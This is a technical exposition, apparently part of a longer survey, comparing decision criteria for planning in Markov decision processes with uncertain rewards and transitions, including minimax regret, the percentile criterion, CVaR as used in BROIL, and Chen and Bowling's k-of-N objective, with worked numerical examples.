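If the transition probabilities are also uncertain, the same policy has different occupancy frequencies in each candidate process. The linear program for a finite list then no longer works, because it uses a single f for every process. Lutz and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic policy for a list of such processes is NP-hard. Their proof turns any formula from a standard hard problem in logic into a list of processes for which some policy has zero regret exactly when the formula can be true.

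Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)*, work with samples that each specify all the rewards and transition probabilities of a process with a fixed number of steps. Each sample can represent a whole map, so the set of samples can reflect that an obstacle in one place makes an obstacle in another more likely. Their direct method uses a mixed-integer program to minimise the maximum regret over the samples. To calculate a policy's value in a state, the program must multiply the probability of each action by the value of that action, which is difficult because both are unknown. It can represent this product exactly for deterministic policies, where the probabilities are 0 or 1, but approximates it with straight-line segments for randomised policies.

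They also tried two simpler objectives. The first adds up, at each step, the difference between the highest immediate reward available in the current state and the reward of the action taken. It ignores where actions lead. If an agent starts at the left end of a row of three cells and only the right end gives a reward, staying put counts as a perfect policy, because no action in the first cell gives an immediate reward. *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, an earlier paper by Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, stated that this measure never exceeds the true regret, but the 2017 paper says that it can be higher or lower.

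The second approach is a local search on the true regret. It starts with a random policy and changes the action probabilities one time step at a time. With the other steps fixed, the value in each sample is linear in those probabilities, so a linear program can find the best change. The search cycles through the steps until no change at a single step lowers the maximum regret.

Ahmed and colleagues tested these methods on a disaster rescue problem, with uncertain locations for obstacles and rewards on a grid, and on an inventory problem with uncertain demand. They calculated each policy from 15 samples and measured its maximum regret on 250. They chose the 15 samples so that their best policies differed as much as possible. In a test of this approach on a small grid, the maximum regret on the larger set differed by less than 10%.

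The local search had the lowest maximum regret in every test except the smallest inventory problem, where the first of the simpler objectives did slightly better (0.0742 compared with 0.0745). On a 10 × 10 rescue grid, the local search reached a maximum regret of 1.413 in about five and a half minutes, compared with 1.428 for the direct method after an hour. With an inventory of up to 30 items, the local search reached 1.756 in two minutes, compared with 2.010 for the direct method after an hour. The direct method approximated the products and often ran out of time, while the local search had ten random starts, so these results do not mean that a local optimum is better than a global one. In the inventory problem, the regret-based policies also had much higher average values than maximin policies, although the difference shrank as costs rose relative to revenue.

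For maximin, independence between state-action pairs made uncertain transitions manageable, because the agent could calculate the worst case one step at a time. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, derive a similar recursion for regret in problems that end when the agent reaches a goal. In terms of rewards, it is

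Reg(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) [ gap(s, a) + Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) Reg(s′) ]

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and gap(s, a) is the value lost by taking a once and then acting optimally. For a single known process, the total regret is exactly the expected sum of these gaps. For an uncertain process, the algorithm lets an opponent pick a new sample at every step, after seeing the agent's action.

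The result of this recursion is best treated as an upper bound on the minimax regret. Rigter and colleagues state that it is exact if the uncertainties are independent, but a simple case contradicts them. Suppose there is one decision with two actions, and each action independently has a reward of 0 or 1. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them has a maximum regret of 0.5. The recursion gives a regret of 1, because it lets an opponent see the action first and then make its reward 0 and the other reward 1. The gap depends on the rewards of all the actions, and independence does not stop the opponent from changing them between calculations. Regan and Boutilier had warned that choosing rewards separately at each stage would give the opponent too much power.

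When uncertainties depend on each other, Rigter and colleagues make the opponent keep the same sample for n steps. A larger n brings the opponent closer to one who must choose a single process, but takes more computation. Lutz and colleagues instead search for an exact answer among deterministic policies, ruling out large groups of policies whose maximum regret cannot be lower than the best found so far. On their benchmarks, this method's policies were about as good as those of earlier methods, and it proved them optimal much more often.

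They focus mainly on cases where the agent learns which process is true shortly before it acts, but can prepare only a few policies. Going from one policy to two reduced the maximum regret the most, often to almost zero. The running example shows how this can happen. P is best under r1 and r3, and M is best under r2, so an agent that prepares both has no regret under any of the three.

### Choosing which questions to ask

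If the agent can ask a person about the reward function, the regret calculation can also help it decide what to ask. Suppose the agent in the running example asks whether driving over the strange patch would be a disaster. If the answer is no, r1 and r3 remain, and P has no regret under either. If the answer is yes, M is the best policy. Either answer reduces the maximum regret from 27 to 0, even if nobody has said how much a clean floor is worth.

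The maximin criterion gives the agent no reason to seek that answer. M already guarantees 10, and the agent cannot get more than 10 under r2 even if it knows r2 is true. Asking therefore does not raise the reward the agent can guarantee in advance.

Regan and Boutilier tested this idea with questions of the form "Is r(s, a) ≥ b?", where b is the midpoint between the current bounds on r(s, a). Each answer halves the range. They compared two ways of choosing the state-action pair. The first picks the pair with the widest range. The second multiplies the width by how often the agent's current policy, or the opponent's, takes that action in that state, and picks the pair with the largest product. This weighting avoids questions about rewards that neither policy collects, which cannot affect the difference between the policies' values.

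The first experiment used 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. When the agent used minimax regret and the second method of choosing questions, the maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was already close to the best one after fewer than 50 questions, but proving this took more. At the end, 67.8% of the total width of the reward ranges remained. Always asking about the widest range left only 15.6% but reduced the regret more slowly. Most of the questions the second method skipped were about rewards that didn't affect the choice of policy.

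The second experiment divided computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 10 actions. The maximum regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered an average of 106.5 different state-action pairs, or 12% of the 900. When the agent used the maximin policy to choose questions instead, they covered just over 68% of the pairs, and the resulting policies were worse by every measure, including their guaranteed minimum value. The regret figures for this experiment are approximate because they come from the faster method that allows fractions.

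These results show that regret is a good guide to which questions matter. A maximin calculation produces only a policy and a bad reward function, while the regret calculation also produces the opponent's competing policy, which indicates where the agent might be giving up reward. The maximum regret indicates when further questions can no longer help.

The experiments are weaker evidence about which policy to follow when there are no more questions to ask. Once the maximum regret is zero, the policy is the best one under every remaining reward function, so it is also optimal under maximin and the percentile criterion. The choice of criterion matters only while some regret remains. At that stage, the minimax regret policies fell short of the best policy for the true reward by much less than the maximin policies did, but minimax regret is designed to limit that loss. The simulated users also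 never made mistakes. One wrong answer from a real person could remove the true reward function from the set, and a maximum regret of zero would then guarantee nothing about the policy's loss under the true reward.

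## The percentile criterion: a value reached with a stated probability

Maximin and minimax regret ignore probabilities, so r2 has the same effect on the choice whether its chance of being true is one in twenty or one in a billion. An agent that maximises expected value uses the probabilities but ignores the spread: a certain value of 10 is as good to it as an even chance of 0 or 20. The percentile criterion takes account of both, and a single number, η, sets how much risk the agent accepts. The agent solves

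maximise y over all f and y, subject to P(r · f ≥ y) ≥ η

where P is the probability under the reward distribution. The solution consists of a policy and a number y, and the policy's value is at least y with probability at least η. In finance, y is the value at risk.

Delage and Mannor proposed the criterion for Markov decision processes in 2007. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010), they studied which versions of the problem a computer can solve efficiently. Their starting point is that designers who plan with a model estimated from data often find that the policy performs quite differently from what the model predicted. Planning with a single estimate gives no warning of this. The percentile criterion also gives the designer y, which *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes as a high-confidence lower bound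 on the true return.

Some planning problems already have this form. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, consider a relief agency that has to keep food and medicine in stock during a war or famine, when demand, donations and spoilage are hard to predict. The percentile criterion gives the smallest budget that covers the agency's expected costs with probability η.

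At η = 1, the criterion is the same as maximin over every reward function with a positive probability. As η approaches 0, the agent plans for the best case. In the running example, P reaches 100 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.95, and no other policy does better at either level. Above 0.95, the guarantee has to cover all three reward functions, so the agent switches to M. It never picks R, although R has the highest expected value and the smallest maximum regret of the three policies. When there are only a few reward functions, raising η can leave the chosen policy unchanged over a wide range, then suddenly replace the boldest policy with the most cautious one. The trade-off is more gradual when the distribution over reward functions is smoother.

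### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose that the reward vector r has a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean r̄ and covariance matrix C. The diagonal of C contains the variance of each r(s, a), and the other entries describe how the uncertainties about different rewards move together. The value r · f is a weighted sum of the rewards, so it is also normal. Its mean is r̄ · f, and its standard deviation is σ = √(f · Cf). Therefore

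P(r · f ≥ y) = Φ((r̄ · f − y) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. Let z be the number for which Φ(z) = η, which is about 1.28 for η = 0.9. The constraint holds whenever (r̄ · f − y) / σ is at least z, so the highest y that a policy can guarantee is

y = r̄ · f − z √(f · Cf)

The agent maximises this expression over f. It is the expected value minus a penalty for uncertainty, and η determines the size of the penalty.

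For η of at least 0.5, z is zero or positive. The standard deviation is the length of the vector C^(1/2) f, which is a convex function of f, so the problem is a second-order cone program:

maximise r̄ · f − z t, subject to

- the length of C^(1/2) f is at most t
- the same conditions on f as in the maximin program

In *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) note that commercial solvers handle such programs efficiently. When the stated probability is below 0.5, z is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. The agent then prefers uncertainty, and the problem may have many local maxima.

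To see how the penalty works, suppose a factory can repair a machine early or run it until it breaks. Early repair has an expected value of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Late repair has an expected value of 12, but its standard deviation is 4 because nobody knows much about the cost of a breakdown. The table shows what each policy guarantees.

| η | z | Early repair | Late repair |
|---|---|---|---|
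| 0.5 | 0 | 10.00 | 12.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 9.33 | 9.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 8.72 | 6.87 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 7.67 | 2.69 |

The ranking flips where 10 − z = 12 − 4z, which gives z = 2/3 and an η just below 0.75. Maximin can't compare these policies because a normal distribution has no lowest value.

Mixing can improve the guarantee. If the uncertainties about the two policies are independent, choosing early repair with probability 0.85 and late repair with probability 0.15 gives an expected value of 10.3 and a standard deviation of 1.04. At η = 0.9 the mixture guarantees 8.97, more than either policy alone. An investor gains from holding several assets for the same reason. (As with minimax regret, the value here is an average over the agent's random choice.)

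The same effect appears within a single policy. Suppose each of five actions has an uncertain reward with a standard deviation of 2. A policy that takes one of them with an occupancy of 5 has a standard deviation of 10. If the five rewards are independent, a policy that takes each action with an occupancy of 1 has a standard deviation of 4.5. At η = 0.9 the penalties are 12.8 and 5.7. The risk an action adds therefore depends on what the policy does elsewhere, so the agent can't plan one state at a time as it would in an ordinary Markov decision process.

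The criterion also gives the agent a reason to learn, which maximin often doesn't. The 2007 paper by Delage and Mannor includes a strategy for deciding when it is worth paying to reduce the uncertainty. Suppose a study of past breakdowns in the factory would cut the standard deviation for late repair from 4 to 2. The study might raise or lower the expected value, but the average guarantee for late repair at η = 0.9 would rise from 6.87 to 9.44. Late repair would then often be the better choice.

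*Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Xia, Liu and Lisser, 2023) uses the formula for elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal and the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. Only the multiplier z changes. But Ruan and colleagues point out that the formula does not hold for all distributions. In the running example, P has an expected value of 41 and a standard deviation of about 239, so the normal formula gives it a guarantee of −266 at η = 0.9, when the correct figure is 100. The formula gives R 39 instead of 80, and gives M the correct figure of 10. An agent using the formula would therefore choose R, but would choose P under the exact criterion. The approximation looks more sensible here because the variance includes the −1000 that the exact percentile leaves out. It is still a different criterion, and its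 guarantee could be too high for another distribution.

### Why the general problem is hard

Most posteriors over reward functions are not normal, and an agent usually has only N sampled rewards, each with probability 1/N. Its policy must reach y under at least ηN of them, and the agent can ignore the rest. Once the agent chooses which samples to ignore, the maximin linear program finds the best policy for the others, but the number of possible choices grows quickly with N. With η = 0.9, there are 190 ways to ignore two of 20 samples and about 17 trillion ways to ignore ten of 100.

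A solver can find the best solution to a linear program by steady improvement, even though the number of candidates is enormous, so a large number of combinations does not by itself make a problem hard. Under the percentile criterion, however, steady improvement can fail. Suppose there are three equally likely reward functions and η is 2/3. Policy A has values of 10, 10 and 0, and policy B has values of 0, 11 and 11, so A guarantees 10 and B guarantees 11. An even mixture of them has values of 5, 10.5 and 5.5, and guarantees only 5.5. If an algorithm starts at A and moves gradually towards B, the guarantee falls at first, so the algorithm may never find B.

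Given a list of samples, the agent looks for an f that satisfies as many of the inequalities rₖ · f ≥ y as possible. Finding a point that satisfies the most inequalities in a list is a well-known NP-hard problem. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report Delage and Mannor's result that percentile optimisation is NP-hard for general reward distributions, even when the agent knows the transition probabilities.

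Integer programming can still give an exact answer for a short list. When only the rewards are uncertain, the program is

maximise y, subject to

- rₖ · f ≥ y − L (1 − bₖ) for every k from 1 to N
- p₁b₁ + … + p_N b_N ≥ η, where pₖ is the probability of rₖ
- each bₖ is 0 or 1
- the same conditions on f as in the maximin program

If bₖ = 1, the guarantee covers the reward function rₖ. If bₖ = 0, the large constant L switches off the constraint for rₖ. In the running example at η = 0.9, the solver sets b₁ to 1 and the others to 0, and finds P with y = 100.

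Meraklı and Küçükyavuz solve a harder version, in which each sample specifies both the costs and the transition probabilities. Their program contains the same kind of products of unknowns as in Ahmed and colleagues' work on regret. The program is exact for deterministic policies, but for randomised policies a linear approximation gives only a bound on the answer.

To shrink the problem, they first find the best value under each sample, as if the agent could use a different policy for each, and take the percentile of those values. No single policy can guarantee more than this percentile. In the running example, the best values are 100, 10 and 20, so the limit at η = 0.95 is 20. Once the agent knows a policy that guarantees 20, it can also fix b₂ at 0, because no policy is worth more than 10 under r2.

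Their faster, approximate method selects samples in descending order of best value until their total probability reaches η, then looks for a maximin policy over those samples. At η = 0.95 it selects r1 and r3, and the maximin policy for that pair is P, the correct answer. The method can fail when the selected samples require conflicting policies. With uncertain transitions even the maximin step is hard, so Meraklı and Küçükyavuz replace it with an easier problem in which an opponent may switch samples at every step. Steimle (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, observes that exact integer programs for processes with several candidate models had until then worked only on small problems.

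Another approach is to apply maximin to a set that contains the true parameters with probability η, such as one of Iyengar's confidence regions. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* does this for uncertain transitions. It requires η to be above one half because planning for the worst case makes no sense for a risk-seeking agent.

The guarantee is valid but can be far too cautious. For normally distributed rewards, a natural choice is the ellipsoid around r̄ that contains the true reward vector with probability η. The lowest value of a policy over this ellipsoid is

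r̄ · f − ρ √(f · Cf)

which has the same form as the exact percentile, with a larger multiplier ρ in place of z. At η = 0.9, z is 1.28, but ρ is 2.15 for two unknown rewards and 7.95 for fifty. With two unknown rewards, the calculated guarantee for early repair falls from 8.72 to 7.85, a value that the policy actually reaches with probability 0.98. With fifty, it falls to 2.05. The reason is that the ellipsoid has to contain the whole reward vector, and the criterion concerns only one weighted sum of its entries. Most reward vectors outside the ellipsoid would have done the policy no harm.

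The percentile problem is also NP-hard in general when the transitions are uncertain. For this case, Delage and Mannor replaced it with an approximate objective based on the data. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, the error of the resulting policy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The approximate objective is not convex either, but standard global search methods found useful solutions in practice.

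### Uncertain rewards and random outcomes

The factory above is a much simplified form of the machine replacement problem, which Delage and Mannor used in 2010 and several later papers have borrowed. In the version in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), a machine wears down through eight states. It earns 20 per period in the first seven and nothing in the eighth. A normal repair period earns 18 and a long one earns 10, and γ is 0.8. The transition probabilities are uncertain in that experiment, and the policy that was best for the estimated probabilities lost value even when the estimates were only slightly wrong. In *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022), the maintenance costs are uncertain instead. The factory owner has many machines, and can calculate a repair policy for one and apply it to all.

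The value of a policy already averages over luck, such as a machine breaking sooner than expected. This is reasonable for a factory with many machines, because luck largely cancels out across them. An error in the estimated cost of a breakdown, however, affects every machine in the same way. Suppose luck contributes a standard deviation of 5 to each machine's total reward, and uncertainty about the costs contributes 4. For the average over 100 independent machines, luck contributes only 0.5, but uncertainty about the costs still contributes 4. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz give this as their reason for averaging over luck and guarding only against uncertain parameters.

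Many papers on "quantile" or "value-at-risk" planning instead assume that the agent knows the reward function, and they maximise a percentile of the total reward from a single run. Suppose an agent accepts a bet that pays 0 or 20 depending on a coin toss. The bet's value, which is an expectation, is certain to be 10, so the percentile criterion as defined here gives 10 at η = 0.9. If the payment depends instead on which of two equally likely reward functions is true, the value is 0 or 20, and the criterion gives 0. The total reward has the same distribution in both cases, so its percentile at the same level would be 0 in both.

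The two problems also need different algorithms. When outcomes are random, the best action can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. An agent that needs a total of 10 and has one step left should take a guaranteed reward of 1 if it has 9, but gamble on a reward of 5 if it has only 5. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, fix a target, find the policy with the smallest probability of falling below it, and then search for the best target. They prove that for a fixed number of steps, an agent that can take its history into account never needs to randomise. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, also maximise a quantile of a run's outcome, and test their algorithm on data-centre control.

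When the agent cannot see the uncertain rewards, remembering the past gains nothing but randomising can help, as with maximin. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz give an example with two actions and two equally likely samples. At η = 0.9 the guarantee has to cover both samples, so choosing by coin toss gives a better guarantee than always taking the same action.

### Quantiles as a theory of choice

The percentile criterion has a justification in decision theory. In 1988 the economist Charles Manski proposed that a person might rank actions by a quantile of their outcomes, such as the median, instead of by expected utility. In 2010 Marzena Rostek derived this rule from axioms about a person's choices, much as Savage had done for expected utility. In Rostek's theory, maximin and its optimistic counterpart are the extreme cases, in which the person considers only the lowest or the highest quantile.

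A quantile requires only an ordering of the outcomes. If a treatment can leave a patient worse, unchanged or better, we can find the median result without assigning numbers to those outcomes. An expected value requires the numbers. In the running example, P is worth −1000 under r2, but a designer may know only that driving over the patch would be very bad. With everything else fixed, P has a higher expected value than R if that outcome is worth more than −385, and a lower one if it is worth less. At η = 0.9, the percentile criterion selects P in either case, so the designer doesn't need to choose an exact value.

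This defence covers only part of the problem. The value of a policy is already an expected sum, so the numbers in each reward function still have to be meaningful. The agent also has to compare values across reward functions, for instance by judging that 80 under r1 is better than 20 under r3, though it doesn't need to know how much better.

A quantile is also easier to estimate because it ignores extreme values. Ruan and colleagues tested this with a single decision between two actions, where the second action's reward was always higher than the first's by a fixed amount. The rewards followed Student's t-distributions, which produce more extreme values than a normal distribution. A simulated decision-maker saw 1,000 samples for each action and chose the one with the better estimated value at risk or the better estimated conditional value at risk, which is an average over the worst outcomes.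 The fixed amount was a percentage of the risk measure being tested, which put the actions further apart in the conditional value at risk tests. Even though the actions were closer together in the value at risk tests, the decision-maker chose correctly more often in them, and the difference grew as the tails became heavier. An agent with few samples from a heavy-tailed reward distribution therefore has a practical reason to prefer a percentile.

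The drawback is that improvements in the tail do not raise a policy's score. If a fourth policy matched P under r1 and r3 but were worth 0 under r2, the percentile criterion at η = 0.9 would rank the two equally, even though the fourth policy is never worse than P and avoids P's disastrous result under r2. The agent therefore needs at least a rule for breaking ties.

Ruan and colleagues maximise a weighted average of the expected value and the percentile, while also allowing for errors in the reward distribution. In their experiments this did better than using either part alone, both on average and at the percentiles they tested. In the running example, with η = 0.9, equal weights and no allowance for such errors, the weighted average is 70.5 for P, 75.9 for R and 10 for M. The agent would choose R, because the expected value includes the disaster that the percentile leaves out.

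## Averaging over the worst sampled rewards

At η = 0.9, the percentile criterion selects P but does not account for P's value of −1000 under r2. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) includes that value because it averages over the worst 1 − η share of the reward distribution. It therefore depends on how bad the tail is as well as where it begins. Unlike maximin, it also depends on how likely the bad reward functions are.

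### How much of the tail to average

In the running example, every policy does at least as well under r1 as under r3, and at least as well under r3 as under r2. The worst 10% of the distribution therefore consists of r2 and r3 in equal parts. The worst 20% also includes r1, which has half the weight in the average.

| Policy | Average over the worst 10% | Average over the worst 20% | Average over everything |
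|---|---|---|---|
| P | −490 | −195 | 41 |
| M | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| R | −2.5 | 38.75 | 71.75 |

An agent that averages over the worst 10% picks M, and one that averages over the worst 20% picks R. The choice changes at about 11.8%. Randomising does not help, because all three policies do worst under the same reward functions. If the agent averages over the worst 5% or less, only r2 counts and it behaves like a maximin agent.

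CVaR also removes the tie from the last section. A policy that matched P under r1 and r3 but was worth 0 under r2 would average 10 over the worst 10%, while P averages −490.

A CVaR guarantee implies a percentile guarantee. The average over the tail cannot be higher than the value where the tail begins, so a policy with a CVaR of 38.75 at η = 0.8 is worth at least 38.75 with probability 0.8 or more. For normally distributed rewards, the two criteria are nearly the same. At η = 0.9, a policy's CVaR is its expected value minus 1.75 standard deviations, while the percentile criterion subtracts 1.28. The percentile criterion would also subtract 1.75 if its η were raised to 0.96. The choice between them matters most when the tail contains values much worse than a normal distribution would predict.

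Brown and colleagues object that the percentile criterion ignores the tail, is NP-hard to optimise, and is not a coherent risk measure. One condition for coherence concerns combining risks. Chen and Bowling explain it in terms of investments in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, where a combined portfolio should be no riskier than the sum of its parts. The percentile criterion handled a combination badly in the last section's example. Policy A was worth 10, 10 and 0 under three equally likely reward functions, policy B was worth 0, 11 and 11, and an even mixture had a lower guarantee than either policy alone. CVaR, taken here as the average over the worst third, is 0 for A, 0 for B and 5 for the mixture. It therefore rewards hedging, and an algorithm that moves gradually from A towards B improves its CVaR straight away.

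### A linear program for sampled rewards

With a finite list of reward functions, one cannot simply average the values at or below the percentile. At η = 0.8, R's percentile value is 80. All of R's values are at or below 80, so their average is 71.75, which is the expected value and not the CVaR. Brown and colleagues use a formula by the mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev that works for any distribution:

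CVaR = max over y of [ y − E[(y − V)₊] / (1 − η) ]

Here V is the policy's value under a reward function drawn from the distribution, and (y − V)₊ is the amount by which V falls short of y, or zero if it doesn't. For R at η = 0.8, the best y is 80. The shortfall is 100 under r2 and 65 under r3, so the expected shortfall is 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 65 = 8.25. Dividing by 0.2 gives 41.25, and 80 − 41.25 = 38.75.

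Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), puts this formula into a linear program. It also includes the expected value, with a parameter λ between 0 and 1 that sets the balance:

maximise λ Σ pₖ (rₖ · f) + (1 − λ) [ y − Σ pₖ zₖ / (1 − η) ], subject to

- zₖ ≥ y − rₖ · f and zₖ ≥ 0 for every k from 1 to N
- the same conditions on f as in the maximin program

The solver chooses f, y and the shortfalls zₖ together. The exact program for the percentile criterion needed a variable bₖ that was 0 or 1, because that criterion depends only on whether a policy reaches y under rₖ. Here the size of the shortfall matters, so zₖ can be any nonnegative number and the program stays linear. Solving it on a laptop took an average of 119 seconds for a grid with 3,600 states, excluding the time to sample the rewards.

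With λ = 0 the agent maximises CVaR alone, and with λ = 1 it maximises expected value. Brown and colleagues include expected value because an agent that considers only unlikely disasters can behave absurdly, as a self-driving car would if it never merged onto a busy highway. CVaR alone also does not reflect outcomes outside the tail. At η = 0.9, a policy worth 1000 under r1 and 10 otherwise would have the same CVaR as M, but any λ above zero breaks the tie. In the original table, at η = 0.9, the agent switches from M to R when λ exceeds about 0.17.

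Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a machine replacement problem with four stages of ageing. In each stage, the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but the cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions and set η to 0.99. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts, while with λ = 0 it always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the two stages before it. Intermediate settings of λ gave up a little expected value for a much better tail. At this η, though, the tail contains only 20 of the 2,000 samples, so the policy depends heavily on them.

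### Regret against a demonstrator

BROIL can also measure performance relative to a person who has demonstrated the task. It then replaces each value rₖ · f with rₖ · f − rₖ · d, where d contains the demonstrator's occupancy frequencies. Brown and colleagues call this baseline regret. It differs from regret as defined here because the demonstrator may be far from optimal, and the agent can outperform them.

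An agent that knows d exactly can copy the demonstrator and obtain a difference of zero under every reward function. With λ = 0, the chosen policy therefore does at least as well as the demonstrator on average over the worst 1 − η share of differences. In practice, the agent has to estimate d from a few demonstrations.

The baseline can change the choice. Suppose η is 0.9 and the demonstrator in the running example follows R. M then falls 70 short of the demonstrator under r1, and P falls 980 short under r2, so the agent also follows R. Plain CVaR at the same level picks M instead.

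The second BROIL experiment shows the same effect on a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs. The agent sees one demonstration that reaches the exit through white cells, which suggests that red cells cost more but not how much more. The demonstration does not cover the upper right of the grid, where a shortcut leads through red. Brown and colleagues inferred a posterior from the demonstration, drew 2,000 reward functions from it and set η to 0.95. With λ = 0 and no baseline, the policy took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells are also costly under some of the sampled rewards and the longer route crosses more of them. With the baseline and λ = 0, the policy avoided red cells. The demonstrator had visited only white cells, so under reward functions that penalise red, the shortcut looked bad compared with the demonstration.

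The baseline version had a higher expected result and a better tail than a worst-case method or a method that ignores risk. Brown and colleagues measured both on the posterior that BROIL had optimised over, so the comparison shows that the linear program optimises its objective, but not which policy is best under the demonstrator's true reward.

### Problems too large for a linear program

The linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, drop both requirements. Their algorithm improves a policy by trial and error, repeating four steps:

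1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score the recorded runs under each of the N sampled rewards, which gives an estimate of the policy's value under each.
3. Find the y that maximises the CVaR formula. It is always one of the N estimated values, so the algorithm only has to check those.
4. Adjust the policy to make actions that did well more likely, with extra weight on the reward functions for which the policy's value is at most y.

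Step 4 weights a reward function in the tail by λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − η) times its probability, and any other by λ times its probability. With λ = 0.5 and η = 0.95, these factors are 10.5 and 0.5, so a reward function in the tail has 21 times as much influence as an equally probable one outside it. Scoring the runs N times takes more computation but no more runs.

In one test, a robot moves towards a goal past grey areas that might help or harm it. The effect of entering is +50 with probability 0.4, +40 with probability 0.3, nothing with probability 0.2, −40 with probability 0.05 and −500 with probability 0.05. The average is +5, so a robot that maximises expected value goes straight through. At λ = 0.45 the robot partly avoided the grey areas, and at low values of λ it took a longer path around nearly all of them. Values near zero made learning unstable, and the policy for λ = 0 had worse expected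 value and CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspect that the instability arises because a reward function's weight changes abruptly when it enters or leaves the tail.

In another test, a robot is given three comparisons between demonstrations, from which it has to learn to pick up trash and stay out of a grey border. The comparisons leave open whether being in the white area is good in itself. With η = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, the robot collected an average of 8.4 pieces per episode. The most informative baseline, a robot that planned for the average reward under the same kind of posterior, collected 1.6. The best of the other methods, which copies the demonstrator's actions, collected 3.4. In the video game Boxing, the algorithm scored 23.9 and none of five alternatives scored above 1.7. For these two tests, Javed and colleagues report results for the value of λ that worked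 best, which favours their method because a designer would have to choose λ without seeing such results.

### Percentile measures

In 2012, Chen and Bowling placed all of these criteria in one family. Take a fixed policy and line up the reward functions from the one under which it does worst to the one under which it does best. Let v(x) be the policy's value at percentile x, so that a share x of the distribution lies below that point. A percentile measure assigns a weight w(x) to each percentile and scores the policy by the weighted average

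∫ w(x) v(x) dx

where x runs from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. The choice of weights determines the criterion:

| Criterion | Weights |
|---|---|
| Expected value | The same for every percentile |
| Maximin | All on the lowest value |
| Percentile criterion | All on the single point x = 1 − η |
| CVaR | The same for every x below 1 − η, and none above |
| BROIL's mixture | High below 1 − η, lower but still positive above |

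This table omits minimax regret because that criterion compares each value with the best achievable value. It belongs to the family only if one replaces values with negative regrets.

Chen and Bowling introduced the k-of-N objective. It draws N reward functions, keeps the k under which the policy does worst, and picks one of those at random. The policy's score is its expected value over this whole process. The 1-of-1 objective is the ordinary expected value, and the 1-of-N objective moves towards maximin as N grows.

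A reward function at percentile x is among the k worst if at most k − 1 of the other N − 1 samples are worse, and each of them is worse with probability x. A function is less likely to be among the k worst as x rises, so the weights fall steadily from the bottom of the distribution to the top. The fall is centred near k/N and becomes sharper as N grows with k/N fixed. In the limit, the objective is the same as CVaR over the worst k/N share.

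For a small N the difference from CVaR can change the decision. In the running example, ten samples include r2 with probability 0.401, include r3 but not r2 with probability 0.250, and are all r1 with probability 0.349. Under 1-of-10, R therefore scores

0.401 × (−20) + 0.250 × 15 + 0.349 × 80 ≈ 23.6

and beats M, although CVaR over the worst 10% picks M. The 1-of-10 objective still puts about 35% of its weight above the tenth percentile, where R does well. Under 10-of-100, which has the same ratio, R scores only about 5.3 and M wins. M also wins under 1-of-20, where R scores about 0.4. With k = 1, the switch from R to M comes when N rises from 14 to 15.

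The k-of-N objective averages over all possible draws of N rewards, so the agent's decision doesn't depend on which rewards happen to be sampled. The 1-of-10 objective therefore differs from planning for the worst of ten sampled rewards, as in Inverse Reward Design, where the agent draws its samples once and its choice depends on whether they include r2. N still affects how cautious the agent is, but it is now part of the objective, so the designer has to choose it deliberately.

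### The k-of-N game

Chen and Bowling find the best policy by treating the objective as a zero-sum game:

1. The agent commits to a policy.
2. Chance draws N reward functions from the reward distribution.
3. An opponent who knows the policy chooses k of them.
4. Chance picks one of the k, and the agent receives the policy's value under it.

The opponent's best move is always to choose the k reward functions under which the policy does worst. A policy that does as well as possible against this opponent is therefore optimal for the k-of-N objective.

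The opponent needs a plan for every possible set of N samples, and there may be infinitely many sets, so writing the game down in full is impossible. Chen and Bowling solve it with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a learning algorithm for games with hidden information, such as poker. "Regret" here has the other meaning mentioned at the start, which is what the algorithm has missed while learning by not taking some action. An agent that uses CFR for the k-of-N objective is therefore not following the minimax regret criterion.

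When only the rewards are uncertain, each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw N new reward functions.
2. Calculate the current policy's value under each and keep the k lowest.
3. For each action in each state, calculate how much better it would have been than the current policy under those k functions, on average, and add the result to a running total.
4. In each state, choose actions with probabilities proportional to their totals, leaving out any action with a negative total.

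Suppose the agent in the running example starts by choosing P, M and R with equal probability, and k is 1. If the first draw includes r2, the current policy is worth about −337 under r2. M would have been better by 347 and R by 317, while P would have been worse by 663. The agent therefore drops P for now and chooses M with probability 0.52 and R with probability 0.48. If every sample in the second draw is r1, the total for R rises and the total for M falls. The probabilities become 0.47 for M and 0.53 for R. Over many rounds, the policy settles near the best one for the objective.

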